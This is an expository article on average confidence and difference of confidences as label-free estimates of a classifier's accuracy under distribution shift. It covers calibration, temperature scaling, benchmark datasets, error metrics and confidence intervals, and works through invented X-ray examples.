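# Average confidence and difference of confidences as estimates of a classifier's accuracy under distribution shift

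## Estimating accuracy when the new data have no labels

Average confidence (AC) and difference of confidences (DoC) estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, and its accuracy is the share of inputs it assigns correctly. Both methods need only the confidence scores that the classifier already produces. AC takes the mean score on the new data as the estimated accuracy, while DoC converts a drop in the mean score into a predicted drop in accuracy. More elaborate methods exist, but these two remain standard baselines. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares a new estimator with both.

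### The problem

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021), which introduced difference of confidences (DoC), gives the example of an X-ray classifier that a practitioner wants to use on images from a new hospital. The new hospital may have different scanners and patients, so the accuracy measured at the old one may no longer hold. Radiologists could label a few hundred of the new images to measure the accuracy there, but that costs money, and they would have to do it again whenever the data changed. In other applications, the labels arrive too late to help, or never. *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common for models already in use.

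The source is the distribution that the classifier's training data came from, and the target is the new distribution. In the set-up of Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, the analyst has the finished classifier, some labelled source data that played no part in its training (held-out data), and target inputs without labels. The aim is a single number, the target accuracy:

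$$\mathrm{Acc}_T = P_{(x,y)\sim T}\big(\hat y(x) = y\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its true class and $\hat y(x)$ is the class that the classifier predicts. Estimating accuracy is a different problem from retraining the classifier to do better at the new hospital. It is also different from finding out which X-rays the classifier gets wrong, because an estimate of the total number of errors can be right even when nobody can tell which images are misclassified.

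A classifier's accuracy on the source data can be a very poor estimate of its accuracy on new data, even when the two datasets look alike. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried was less accurate on the new images, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points.

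### From logits to confidence

A neural network classifier finishes by computing one number for each class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, and the predicted class is the one with the highest. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Take an X-ray classifier with the classes pneumonia, collapsed lung and healthy, and an image whose logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is pneumonia. Its confidence is 0.67, the largest of the probabilities, which is why confidence also goes by the name of maximum softmax probability.

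With three classes the confidence is always at least one third, and with $K$ classes at least $1/K$. Only the gaps between the logits matter, so 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities also add up to 1 for any input, so an X-ray of a knee, which belongs to none of the classes, would still get a prediction and a confidence, possibly a high one.

### Calibration

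Nothing in this arithmetic guarantees that a prediction with confidence 0.67 has a 67% chance of being right. A classifier for which the two agree is calibrated. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence:

$$P\big(\hat y(x) = y \mid \text{confidence} = p\big) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

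Kivimäki and colleagues define calibration with respect to a particular distribution, so a classifier can be calibrated on data from the first hospital and badly miscalibrated on data from the second.

Nobody can check the condition at every value of $p$ with finite data, so people usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 labelled X-rays.

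| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.64 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the absolute values in the last column, weighted by each bin's share of the images. Here it is 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.064, or 6.4%. Keeping the signs gives 0.052, the overconfidence gap, which is the average confidence over all 1,000 images (0.726) minus the overall accuracy (0.674). A classifier that is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others can have a sizeable ECE and an overconfidence gap close to zero.

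Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day typically had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and that an older, smaller network was better calibrated than a deep modern one with higher accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest, plausibly, that this overconfidence arises because training can still reduce the loss by raising the confidence once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly.

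They recommend temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. In the pneumonia example, $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51 and $T = 0.5$ raises it to 0.87. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

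One chooses $T$ by minimising the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class on labelled held-out data. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that this loss is convex in $1/T$, which makes the search easy, and that it has a single minimum as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on those data. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero and every confidence approaches 1, so a held-out set too small to contain any errors will make overconfidence worse.

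Mattei and Loureiro also show that at the best $T$, the observed loss equals the loss one would expect if the model's own probabilities were true. This doesn't guarantee that average confidence equals accuracy, so when one is used to estimate the other, a small gap can remain after temperature scaling, even on source data. They mention a variant, introduced by Clarté and colleagues in 2023, that chooses $T$ to close this gap.

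Guo and colleagues assume throughout that the data used to choose $T$ and the test data come from the same distribution. The new hospital's data come from a different one, so we need an experiment to find out whether a temperature chosen on source data still helps there.

### Kinds of shift, and the datasets that represent them

Guillory and colleagues sort shifts by their cause. A corruption shift (they say "synthetic") is one that a program makes by altering the inputs, for instance by adding noise, blur or fog to photographs. A natural shift comes from how people collected the data. Corruption shifts are cheap, since one can make as many as one likes at any strength and the labels of the clean images still apply. Natural shifts are scarcer, and closer to what happens at the second hospital. Most of the evidence on AC and DoC comes from these datasets:

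- ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it.
- CIFAR-10-C is the companion edition for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes.
- ImageNet-V2 is the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues, with 10,000 new photographs.
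- ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each ImageNet class, and comes from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019).
- ImageNet-Rendition has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, pieces of embroidery and the like, from 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, found that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary images from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.
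- ImageNet-Vid-Robust consists of frames from videos.
- ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs, picked with knowledge of a classifier's predictions so as to make ImageNet models fail. Guillory and colleagues analyse it separately from the other natural shifts for that reason.
- WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts from practical applications. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use two of them: FMoW (satellite images) and Camelyon (medical images).
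- BREEDS merges ImageNet classes into broader ones and tests on subtypes missing from the training data, as if a classifier had learned "dog" from some breeds and then met others. Its four tasks are Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17 and Nonliving-26.

One can also classify shifts by what stays the same. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input has the same chance of belonging to each class as before. In symbols, the source and target distributions have different $p(x)$ but the same $p(y \mid x)$.

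The change at the new hospital is a covariate shift if its patients are older and its scanner is different, but any given image is as likely to show pneumonia as before. If instead pneumonia is more common there but looks the same on the images, the change is a label shift. It may be impossible to tell from unlabelled images which of the two has happened. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which either shift could have produced exactly the same target inputs, but the classifier's accuracy differs between them. An estimator given the same data returns the same number in both situations, so it must be wrong in at least one. They also prove that without some assumption about the shift, the target accuracy cannot be determined, even from complete knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs. AC and DoC therefore depend on assumptions too, and we can only learn how often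 these hold in practice by testing.

### How to score an estimator

To test an estimator, researchers take a target dataset with known labels, withhold the labels from the estimator, and compare its estimate with the true accuracy. The signed error is the estimate minus the true accuracy, so +6 means the estimate is six percentage points too high. Researchers usually summarize the errors with the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages their sizes over many datasets and ignores their signs.

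Suppose one estimator is off by +6 points on each of four datasets, and another by +6, −6, +6 and −6. Both have an MAE of 6 points, but the first overestimates accuracy every time, which is the dangerous direction for the hospital, while the second is right on average. To tell whether a method overestimates accuracy, readers therefore need the signed errors or a scatter plot of estimated against true accuracy, in which overestimates lie above the diagonal. Garg and colleagues print such plots, while Guillory and colleagues report MAE in the body of their paper and put the scatter plots in a supplement.

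Rosenfeld and Garg add two measures that depend on whether the estimate was too high or too low. Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the true error rate is no higher than the predicted one. The other measure is the average gap between the two rates in the remaining cases, where the estimator was too optimistic.

Comparing MAE figures from different papers takes some care. Some papers report 0.05 where others report 5%. Li and colleagues define MAE on error rates instead of accuracies, which gives the same number, but an overestimate of accuracy then appears as an underestimate of error. They also average over several architectures, random seeds and stages of training, so their figure for a method is not directly comparable with that of Guillory and colleagues, who tested a different set of models.

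The "true" accuracy used to judge these estimates is itself measured on a sample. For the 10,000 images of ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of at most ±1 percentage point. Some of the BREEDS shifts tested by Rosenfeld and Garg have as few as 68 test images. With that few, the interval for a classifier that is right about half the time would be about ±12 points, so a difference of several points between estimated and measured accuracy on one such dataset could be due to chance.

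## Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy

For $n$ unlabelled target inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, average confidence is the mean of the classifier's confidences:

$$\mathrm{AC}_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \, p_k(x_i)$$

where $p_k(x_i)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ for input $x_i$. If the X-ray classifier gives three images from the new hospital confidences of 0.90, 0.67 and 0.53, then AC is 0.70, and the estimate is that the classifier is right about 70% of the images there. The formula uses no labels.

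With $K$ classes, confidence is always at least $1/K$, so average confidence (AC) is too. With two classes, AC is at least 50%, so it overestimates the accuracy of any classifier that does worse than chance on the target distribution.

When the target contains only some of the classes, as ImageNet-Rendition does, Guillory and colleagues adjust the formula to take the largest probability among the shared classes. The adjusted formula doesn't rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, so the lower limit no longer applies.

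### A running example

Suppose the X-ray classifier has the following results at the two hospitals. The figures are invented.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (first hospital) | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| Target (new hospital) | 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.15 |

The analyst has labels from the first hospital and so knows everything in the first row, but knows only the average confidence, 0.70, in the second row. The AC estimate of accuracy at the new hospital is therefore 0.70, which is 15 percentage points too high.

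Many papers work with error rates instead of accuracies. AC estimates the error rate as one minus the mean confidence, which is 0.30 in the running example, where the true error rate is 0.45. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) give this formula correctly in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*. Garg and colleagues write that AC estimates the error as the expected maximum softmax confidence, omitting the "one minus". Rosenfeld and Garg repeat the statement almost word for word and also omit the division by $n$. Without the "one minus", the estimated error in the running example would be 0.70. The mistake is almost certainly only in the text, because for a classifier with an accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.9, it would put the estimate off by 80 percentage points, and the errors that Garg and colleagues report for AC are far smaller.

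### Where the estimator came from

Later papers disagree about the origin of AC. Kivimäki and colleagues trace it to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Rosenfeld and Garg cite Guo and colleagues. Guillory and colleagues introduce it as a natural way to predict accuracy and cite no source.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the maximum softmax probability on one input at a time to detect whether the classifier had got that input wrong, and whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes their contribution in the same way and credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

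In practice, a detector of this kind needs a threshold, so that a hospital could, for example, send every image with a confidence below 0.6 to a radiologist. To avoid having to pick one, Hendrycks and Gimpel scored their detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection, this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. These are their results for three image classifiers, where MNIST is a set of handwritten digits:

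| Dataset | Share of predictions that are wrong | AUROC for detecting them | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 97% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 87% | 66% |

The detector worked well, although the wrong predictions also had high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel included the last column as a warning, and call the softmax probability "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation". They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, which can turn a small change in the logits into a large change in the probabilities. They also fed random noise to the MNIST classifier. Its mean confidence on the noise was 91%, but the detector distinguished noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. AC would estimate an accuracy of 91% on the noise images, even though they contain no digits to classify.

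The paper often cited for AC does not estimate accuracy from mean confidence. It does average the confidences, but only to argue against taking them at face value.

The figures for wrong predictions don't show that AC would have failed on the three ordinary test sets, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some confident mistakes. AC equals accuracy when the total confidence of the wrong predictions equals the total amount by which the confidence of the correct ones falls short of 1. Of every 100 predictions on CIFAR-100, about 20.7 are wrong, with a mean confidence of 0.66, so their total confidence is about 13.7. For AC to be right, the confidence of the 79.3 correct ones would also have to fall short by a total of 13.7, which means a mean of about 0.83. The table doesn't give the actual mean for correct predictions, so we can't tell how far off AC would have been.

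### Good ranking does not make the mean right

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't determine how well AC estimates accuracy. Suppose two classifiers each get seven predictions right and three wrong, for an accuracy of 0.70. The first has a confidence of 0.90 whenever it is right and 0.30 whenever it is wrong, so its AC is 0.72. The second has confidences of 0.99 and 0.90, so its AC is 0.96. Both have an AUROC of 100%, because every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, but AC overestimates accuracy by 2 points for the first classifier and 26 points for the second.

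Temperature scaling can also change the average confidence of any two-class model without changing its AUROC. Dividing the logits by a temperature never changes the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same, but the mean can move almost anywhere between 0.5 (at very high temperatures) and 1 (at very low ones).

Confidence can also have the right mean without ranking correct predictions above errors. A classifier that is right 70% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.70 for every input has an AC equal to its accuracy, but its AUROC for detecting errors is 50%, so its confidence can't help decide which X-rays a radiologist should check. Evidence that confidence detects errors well is therefore not evidence that AC estimates accuracy well.

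### The error of AC is the overconfidence gap

Whether AC is right depends on calibration. Let $S$ be the confidence of a prediction on a randomly drawn target input, and let $a(s)$ be the share of correct predictions among those with confidence $s$. The accuracy on the target is the average of these shares over all the confidences that occur there:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_T = \mathbb{E}_T[a(S)]$$

If the classifier is calibrated on the target, $a(s) = s$ at every level of confidence. The right-hand side is then $\mathbb{E}_T[S]$, the expected confidence, which AC estimates from a sample. So AC equals accuracy in expectation. Guillory and colleagues give this as the reason for using AC.

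Without assuming calibration, subtracting accuracy from expected confidence gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AC}_T] - \mathrm{Acc}_T = \mathbb{E}_T[S - a(S)]$$

The right-hand side is the overconfidence gap on the target, so the expected signed error of AC equals this gap. Likewise, on any single batch of images, AC minus the batch's accuracy equals the gap on that batch.

This is nearly a tautology, and Lu and colleagues write that the absolute error of AC measures miscalibration "by definition". It is still useful because it shows that the strength of the shift, the number of classes and the accuracy on source data affect AC's expected error only through the target gap. Even a severe shift adds no expected error if confidence falls as much as accuracy does, but a mild shift can add a lot if confidence doesn't change.

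It also follows that AC does not need full calibration, only that the differences $S - a(S)$ average to zero. The ECE averages the absolute differences, so it can be large even when this holds. However, the size of the gap between AC and the accuracy can never exceed the ECE computed from the same predictions and bins. If the ECE on the target were guaranteed to be at most 3%, AC would be within 3 points of the accuracy. But measuring the ECE on the target requires labels, and with labels one could measure the accuracy directly.

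### Errors that cancel

In this invented set of 1,000 X-rays, AC is exactly right, although the classifier is poorly calibrated:

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.15 |

The average confidence is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.72, and the accuracy is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.72. The two are equal even though the ECE is 12%, because the 300 underconfident predictions offset the 400 overconfident ones.

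Errors that cancel across bins may stop cancelling when the share of images in each bin changes. Suppose that next month 600 of the 1,000 images fall in the top bin and 200 in each of the others, while the average confidence and accuracy within each bin stay the same. AC rises to 0.78, but accuracy rises only to 0.73, so the estimate is now 5 points too high. If confidence had matched accuracy within every bin, AC would have stayed correct under any such change in the mix. An analyst who finds a gap close to zero on source data should therefore also check each bin before trusting AC on new data.

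Errors can also cancel between classes. Say the classifier has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.93 on 900 healthy patients, and an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.53 on 100 patients with pneumonia. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.89 over the whole dataset, so AC estimates the overall accuracy exactly, even though it is 27 points too high for the patients with pneumonia, whom the hospital most needs to find. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports this sort of problem in medical imaging, where some classes are often much rarer than others. Even after temperature scaling, estimates from average confidence had substantial errors on the rare classes. The paper proposes calibrating each class with its own parameters.

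### Unbiasedness and consistency

By 2024 many papers used AC as a baseline, but Kivimäki and colleagues found none that explained the choice in detail or worked out the estimator's theoretical properties. They did so for model monitoring, where predictions arrive in batches of perhaps a few hundred and the goal is to estimate the accuracy of each batch.

The main assumption is that the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the target distribution. Calibration on the source distribution isn't enough. A second assumption is that whether one prediction in a batch is correct is independent of whether the others are. Each prediction is then like the toss of a biased coin whose probability of heads is the prediction's confidence, so a prediction with confidence 0.9 is correct with probability 0.9.

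Given the confidences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in a batch, the expected number of correct predictions is their sum. Dividing this sum by $n$ gives AC, the expected accuracy on the batch. Kivimäki and colleagues prove two results about AC as an estimate of accuracy on the whole target distribution.

Average confidence is unbiased, which means that its estimates over many batches from the same target distribution average out to the true accuracy. The proof is the argument above about expected confidence, which follows from Bayes' rule.

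AC is also consistent, meaning it approaches the true accuracy as the batch grows. The proof bounds its variance by $1/(4n)$. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so a single confidence with mean $\mu$ has a variance of at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is at most 1/4. Averaging $n$ independent confidences divides the variance by $n$. So the standard deviation of AC is at most 5 percentage points for a batch of 100 and half a point for a batch of 10,000.

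The bound on the variance doesn't depend on calibration. As the batch grows, an uncalibrated classifier's AC converges just as quickly as a calibrated one's, but to the wrong number. In the running example, a million X-rays from the new hospital would only bring AC closer to 0.70, while the accuracy is 0.55.

The theory applies to any model, neural network or not, that has calibrated confidence scores and a rule for counting each prediction as right or wrong. If the model predicts a quantity, for example, a prediction could count as right when it falls within a fixed margin of the true value.

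### Confidence intervals

The coin-toss picture also gives a range for the accuracy on a batch. The number of heads in $n$ independent tosses of coins with different biases follows what is known as a Poisson binomial distribution. If $K$ is now the number of correct predictions, then

$$P(K = k) = \sum_{A \in F_k} \; \prod_{i \in A} s_i \prod_{j \notin A} (1 - s_j)$$

where $F_k$ contains every possible choice of $k$ predictions out of the $n$. For each choice, the formula multiplies together the probability that exactly those $k$ predictions are right and all the others wrong.

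As an example, take a batch of ten X-rays, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.5. AC is 0.70. The probability that all ten predictions are right is $0.9^5 \times 0.5^5$, or 1.8%. Doing the same for the other counts gives:

| Number correct | 3 or fewer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 21.9% | 29.9% | 23.8% | 10.3% | 1.8% |

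For a 95% interval, we remove as many counts as possible from each end without removing more than 2.5% of the probability there. This removes counts of 3 or fewer and the count of 10, so the interval runs from 4 to 9 correct, or 40% to 90% accuracy. It contains 97.8% of the probability instead of exactly 95% because the number correct must be a whole number.

An interval that wide isn't much use to a hospital. With 500 images in the same proportions, it narrows to roughly 66% to 74%. The formula above is impractical to apply directly to that many images, since there are more than $10^{130}$ ways to choose 350 predictions out of 500. Kivimäki and colleagues instead use a published algorithm based on the fast Fourier transform, which computes the exact distribution almost instantly.

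The interval's width depends on the individual confidences as well as the batch size. The variance of the number correct is the sum of $s_i(1 - s_i)$, so a prediction with confidence 0.5 adds 0.25, while one with confidence 0.9 adds only 0.09. NannyML, an open-source monitoring library whose developers include two of the paper's authors, estimates accuracy in the same way as AC, but at the time its error bands had the same width for every batch of a given size. It calculated them from labelled reference data, without using the confidences in the batch.

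The same calculation can estimate how well a confidence threshold works. If the hospital sends the five images with confidence 0.5 to a radiologist and accepts the other five predictions, it should expect 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5 errors among those it accepts. This estimate combines Hendrycks and Gimpel's intended use of confidence with the averaging in AC, and it is also correct only if the classifier is calibrated.

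### What the intervals leave out

When Kivimäki and colleagues simulated calibrated confidences, about 95% of the 95% intervals contained the batch's true accuracy. Without calibration, this coverage is not guaranteed, because the intervals account for chance in which predictions turn out correct but assume that each confidence equals the probability that its prediction is correct.

Suppose the 500 images above come from the new hospital of the running example, where AC is also 0.70 but the true accuracy is 55%. The interval of 66% to 74% lies entirely above the true accuracy, and the accuracy on a batch of 500 images would practically never reach it. With ten images, the interval of 40% to 90% is wide enough to contain the batch's accuracy about nine times out of ten. More data therefore make the interval more misleading, because it narrows around the wrong value.

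Overconfidence can also make the interval too narrow. If the model reports 0.95 for predictions that are right 75% of the time, each prediction adds about 0.05 to the calculated variance instead of about 0.19. The interval is then about half as wide as it should be and centred 20 percentage points too high.

Kivimäki and colleagues acknowledge that no real classifier is perfectly calibrated, and expect their results to hold approximately when the calibration error is small. They also note that the intervals do not account for possible mistakes in the training and calibration labels, or for the uncertainty in each confidence, which is only an estimate of the probability that the prediction is correct.

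They advise against relying on AC or similar estimators where the relation between inputs and labels may have changed, which they call concept shift. For example, radiologists at a new hospital might diagnose pneumonia by a stricter standard, which could change the accuracy without changing the images or the confidences. A classifier may also give poor confidences for kinds of input that were absent from the source data. For that case they recommend monitoring the inputs separately, which can at least reveal unfamiliar ones.

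The assumption of independence can also fail. If a batch consists of two nearly identical X-rays from each patient, the classifier will tend to get both right or both wrong. If this always happens, the variance of the number correct doubles, and the interval should be about 40% wider than calculated.

Finally, the interval is for the accuracy on one batch. Even if an analyst knew that accuracy exactly, the accuracy on the next batch from the same hospital would differ by chance. Kivimäki and colleagues prefer to handle this variation separately with control limits, which are used in industrial quality control to mark the bounds outside which a result is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

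None of these precautions uses what the analyst knows about the first hospital. In the running example, the classifier was already 5 points overconfident there, but AC does not use the available labels that show this.

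## Difference of confidences, unfitted and fitted

Difference of confidences (DoC) uses those labels. It compares the classifier's mean confidence at the new hospital with its mean confidence at the first one, where the analyst also knows its accuracy. Mean confidence doesn't need to match accuracy at either hospital, as long as both fall by related amounts from the first hospital to the new one.

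### A precursor in language processing

Elsahar and Gallé used the idea behind difference of confidences in *To Annotate or Not?* (2019) to try to predict how much accuracy a text classifier loses when it moves to a new kind of text. Guillory and colleagues named the method two years later, without citing them.

Elsahar and Gallé used reviews from 23 domains: 21 Amazon product categories, Yelp, and IMDB film reviews. They trained a classifier on each domain to tell positive reviews (four or five stars) from negative ones, then tested it on the other 22, which gave 506 source-target pairs. They did the same for part-of-speech tagging (marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on), with eight domains and 56 pairs.

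For each pair they computed several measures of the shift, none of which requires target labels. CONF is the mean confidence on the source minus the mean confidence on the target, and CONF_CALIB is the same difference after temperature scaling on source data. For comparison, PAD trains a second classifier to tell source texts from target texts and uses its success as the measure. PAD* does the same with the first classifier's internal representation of each text instead of the text itself.

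For each measure, a straight line converts its value on the target into a predicted drop in accuracy. The line was fitted to the measure's values and the true drops in accuracy on other domains, which had labels. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE) of these predictions in percentage points.

| Method | Sentiment | Part-of-speech tagging | Sentiment, with domain tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean drop | 5.2 | 1.06 | 4.35 |
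| CONF | 2.85 | 0.89 | 2.88 |
| CONF_CALIB | 2.67 | 1.12 | 2.81 |
| PAD | 2.51 | 1.24 | 4.35 |
| PAD* | 2.15 | 0.89 | 4.6 |

On sentiment, the confidence measures had roughly half the error of guessing the mean, although PAD* did better still. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, because each domain had only 1,000 test reviews, which gives its measured accuracy a standard error of about one point. The tagging results are less informative because guessing the mean was off by only about a point. CONF_CALIB did slightly worse, although the paper states that all its measures improve on this baseline.

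For the last column, Elsahar and Gallé repeated the experiment with one tag at the start of every source review and a different tag at the start of every target review. The tags have nothing to do with whether a review is positive, but they make the two domains trivial to tell apart. PAD reached its maximum for every pair, so it did exactly as well as guessing the mean, and PAD* did slightly worse. The errors of the confidence measures hardly changed, presumably because the tags did not help the classifiers predict sentiment. Something similar could happen with X-rays if each hospital stamped its name in a corner of the image, which would make the hospitals easy to distinguish without making pneumonia any harder to recognise.

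### The two estimators

Guillory and colleagues define DoC as the same difference as CONF:

$$\mathrm{DoC} = \mathrm{AC}_S - \mathrm{AC}_T$$

where $\mathrm{AC}_S$ and $\mathrm{AC}_T$ are the average confidences on source and target. It is positive when the classifier is less confident on the target. In the running example, average confidence is 0.85 at the first hospital and 0.70 at the new one, so DoC is 0.15.

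Unfitted DoC assumes that accuracy falls by exactly as much as confidence:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T = \mathrm{Acc}_S - \mathrm{DoC}$$

The accuracy at the first hospital is 0.80, so the estimate for the new one is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The true accuracy there is 0.55, and average confidence (AC) gave an estimate of 0.70.

Fitted DoC instead learns from data how much accuracy tends to fall for a given drop in confidence. The procedure has four steps:

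1. Collect some labelled datasets that differ from the source. These are the fitting sets.
2. For each one, compute DoC and the true drop in accuracy, both relative to the source.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the accuracy drop from DoC, choosing the line with the smallest total squared error.
4. Compute DoC on the unlabelled target, use the line to predict the accuracy drop, and subtract it from the source accuracy.

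With an intercept $a$ and a slope $b$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T = \mathrm{Acc}_S - (a + b \cdot \mathrm{DoC})$$

Guillory and colleagues fit a separate line for each model. They also tried a small neural network in place of the line and got similar results.

Suppose the analyst makes three fitting sets by altering labelled X-rays from the first hospital. These figures are invented:

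| Fitting set | Average confidence | DoC | Accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Blur | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The slope of the least-squares line through the origin is the sum of DoC × accuracy drop divided by the sum of DoC², or 0.0774 / 0.0516 = 1.5. The predicted drop at the new hospital is then 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225, so the estimated accuracy is 0.575, only 2.5 percentage points too high.

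A line through the origin predicts no drop in accuracy when confidence stays the same. Guillory and colleagues' formula does not show whether their lines have an intercept. Adding an intercept makes little difference here. The best-fitting line then has a slope of 1.41 and an intercept of 0.013, and its estimate for the new hospital still rounds to 0.575.

### Names and signs

Papers use the name "DoC" for different estimators. Guillory and colleagues use it both for the difference itself and for the fitted estimator, and call the unfitted estimator "DoC-Feat". Garg and colleagues and most later papers use "DOC" for the unfitted estimator. Li and colleagues, for instance, say that difference of confidence is also known as DOC-Feat. A result for "DoC" in Guillory and colleagues' 2021 paper is therefore not comparable with a result for "DOC" in most later papers.

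Several papers also print the formulas with a wrong sign. Guillory and colleagues define the accuracy gap as source accuracy minus target accuracy, but then say to add it to the source accuracy. In the running example, this would make the unfitted estimate 0.80 + 0.15 = 0.95. They almost certainly subtracted it in their experiments, because adding a predicted drop gives a worse estimate than assuming no drop, and their reported errors are much smaller than adding it would produce.

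Garg and colleagues write the formula in terms of error rates and subtract the difference of confidences from the source error. For the new hospital, this gives 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, but the true error rate is 0.45. The correct formula adds the difference, which gives 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Elsahar and Gallé define the drop as source error minus target error, which is negative when accuracy falls, although their plots show the drops as positive.

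### When the target has only some of the classes

ImageNet-Rendition covers 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the video frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust cover 30. If those classes are easier than the rest, comparing them with the whole source dataset would mix the effect of the shift with the effect of the easier classes.

Guillory and colleagues therefore remove the source images whose class doesn't occur in the target, and compute the source accuracy on the rest. On both datasets, they take the largest probability among the shared classes only. They describe ImageNet-Sketch as having 200 classes too, although the full dataset has 1,000, so either they used a subset or the description is wrong.

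Leaving the shared classes' probabilities unscaled lowers AC. The X-ray from earlier had probabilities of 0.67 for pneumonia, 0.24 for collapsed lung and 0.09 for healthy. If nobody at the new hospital has a collapsed lung, the largest shared probability is 0.67 unscaled and 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.09) = 0.88 rescaled. Rescaling divides by the shared classes' total probability, so it raises the value whenever the model gives any probability to an absent class and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

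If the classifier's three probabilities are correct for a population with all three conditions, the rescaled value would be the right one. Ruling out collapsed lungs raises the chance of pneumonia to 0.88, so a classifier that only chose between pneumonia and healthy would be right on 88% of such images. The unscaled formula would underestimate its accuracy by 21 points.

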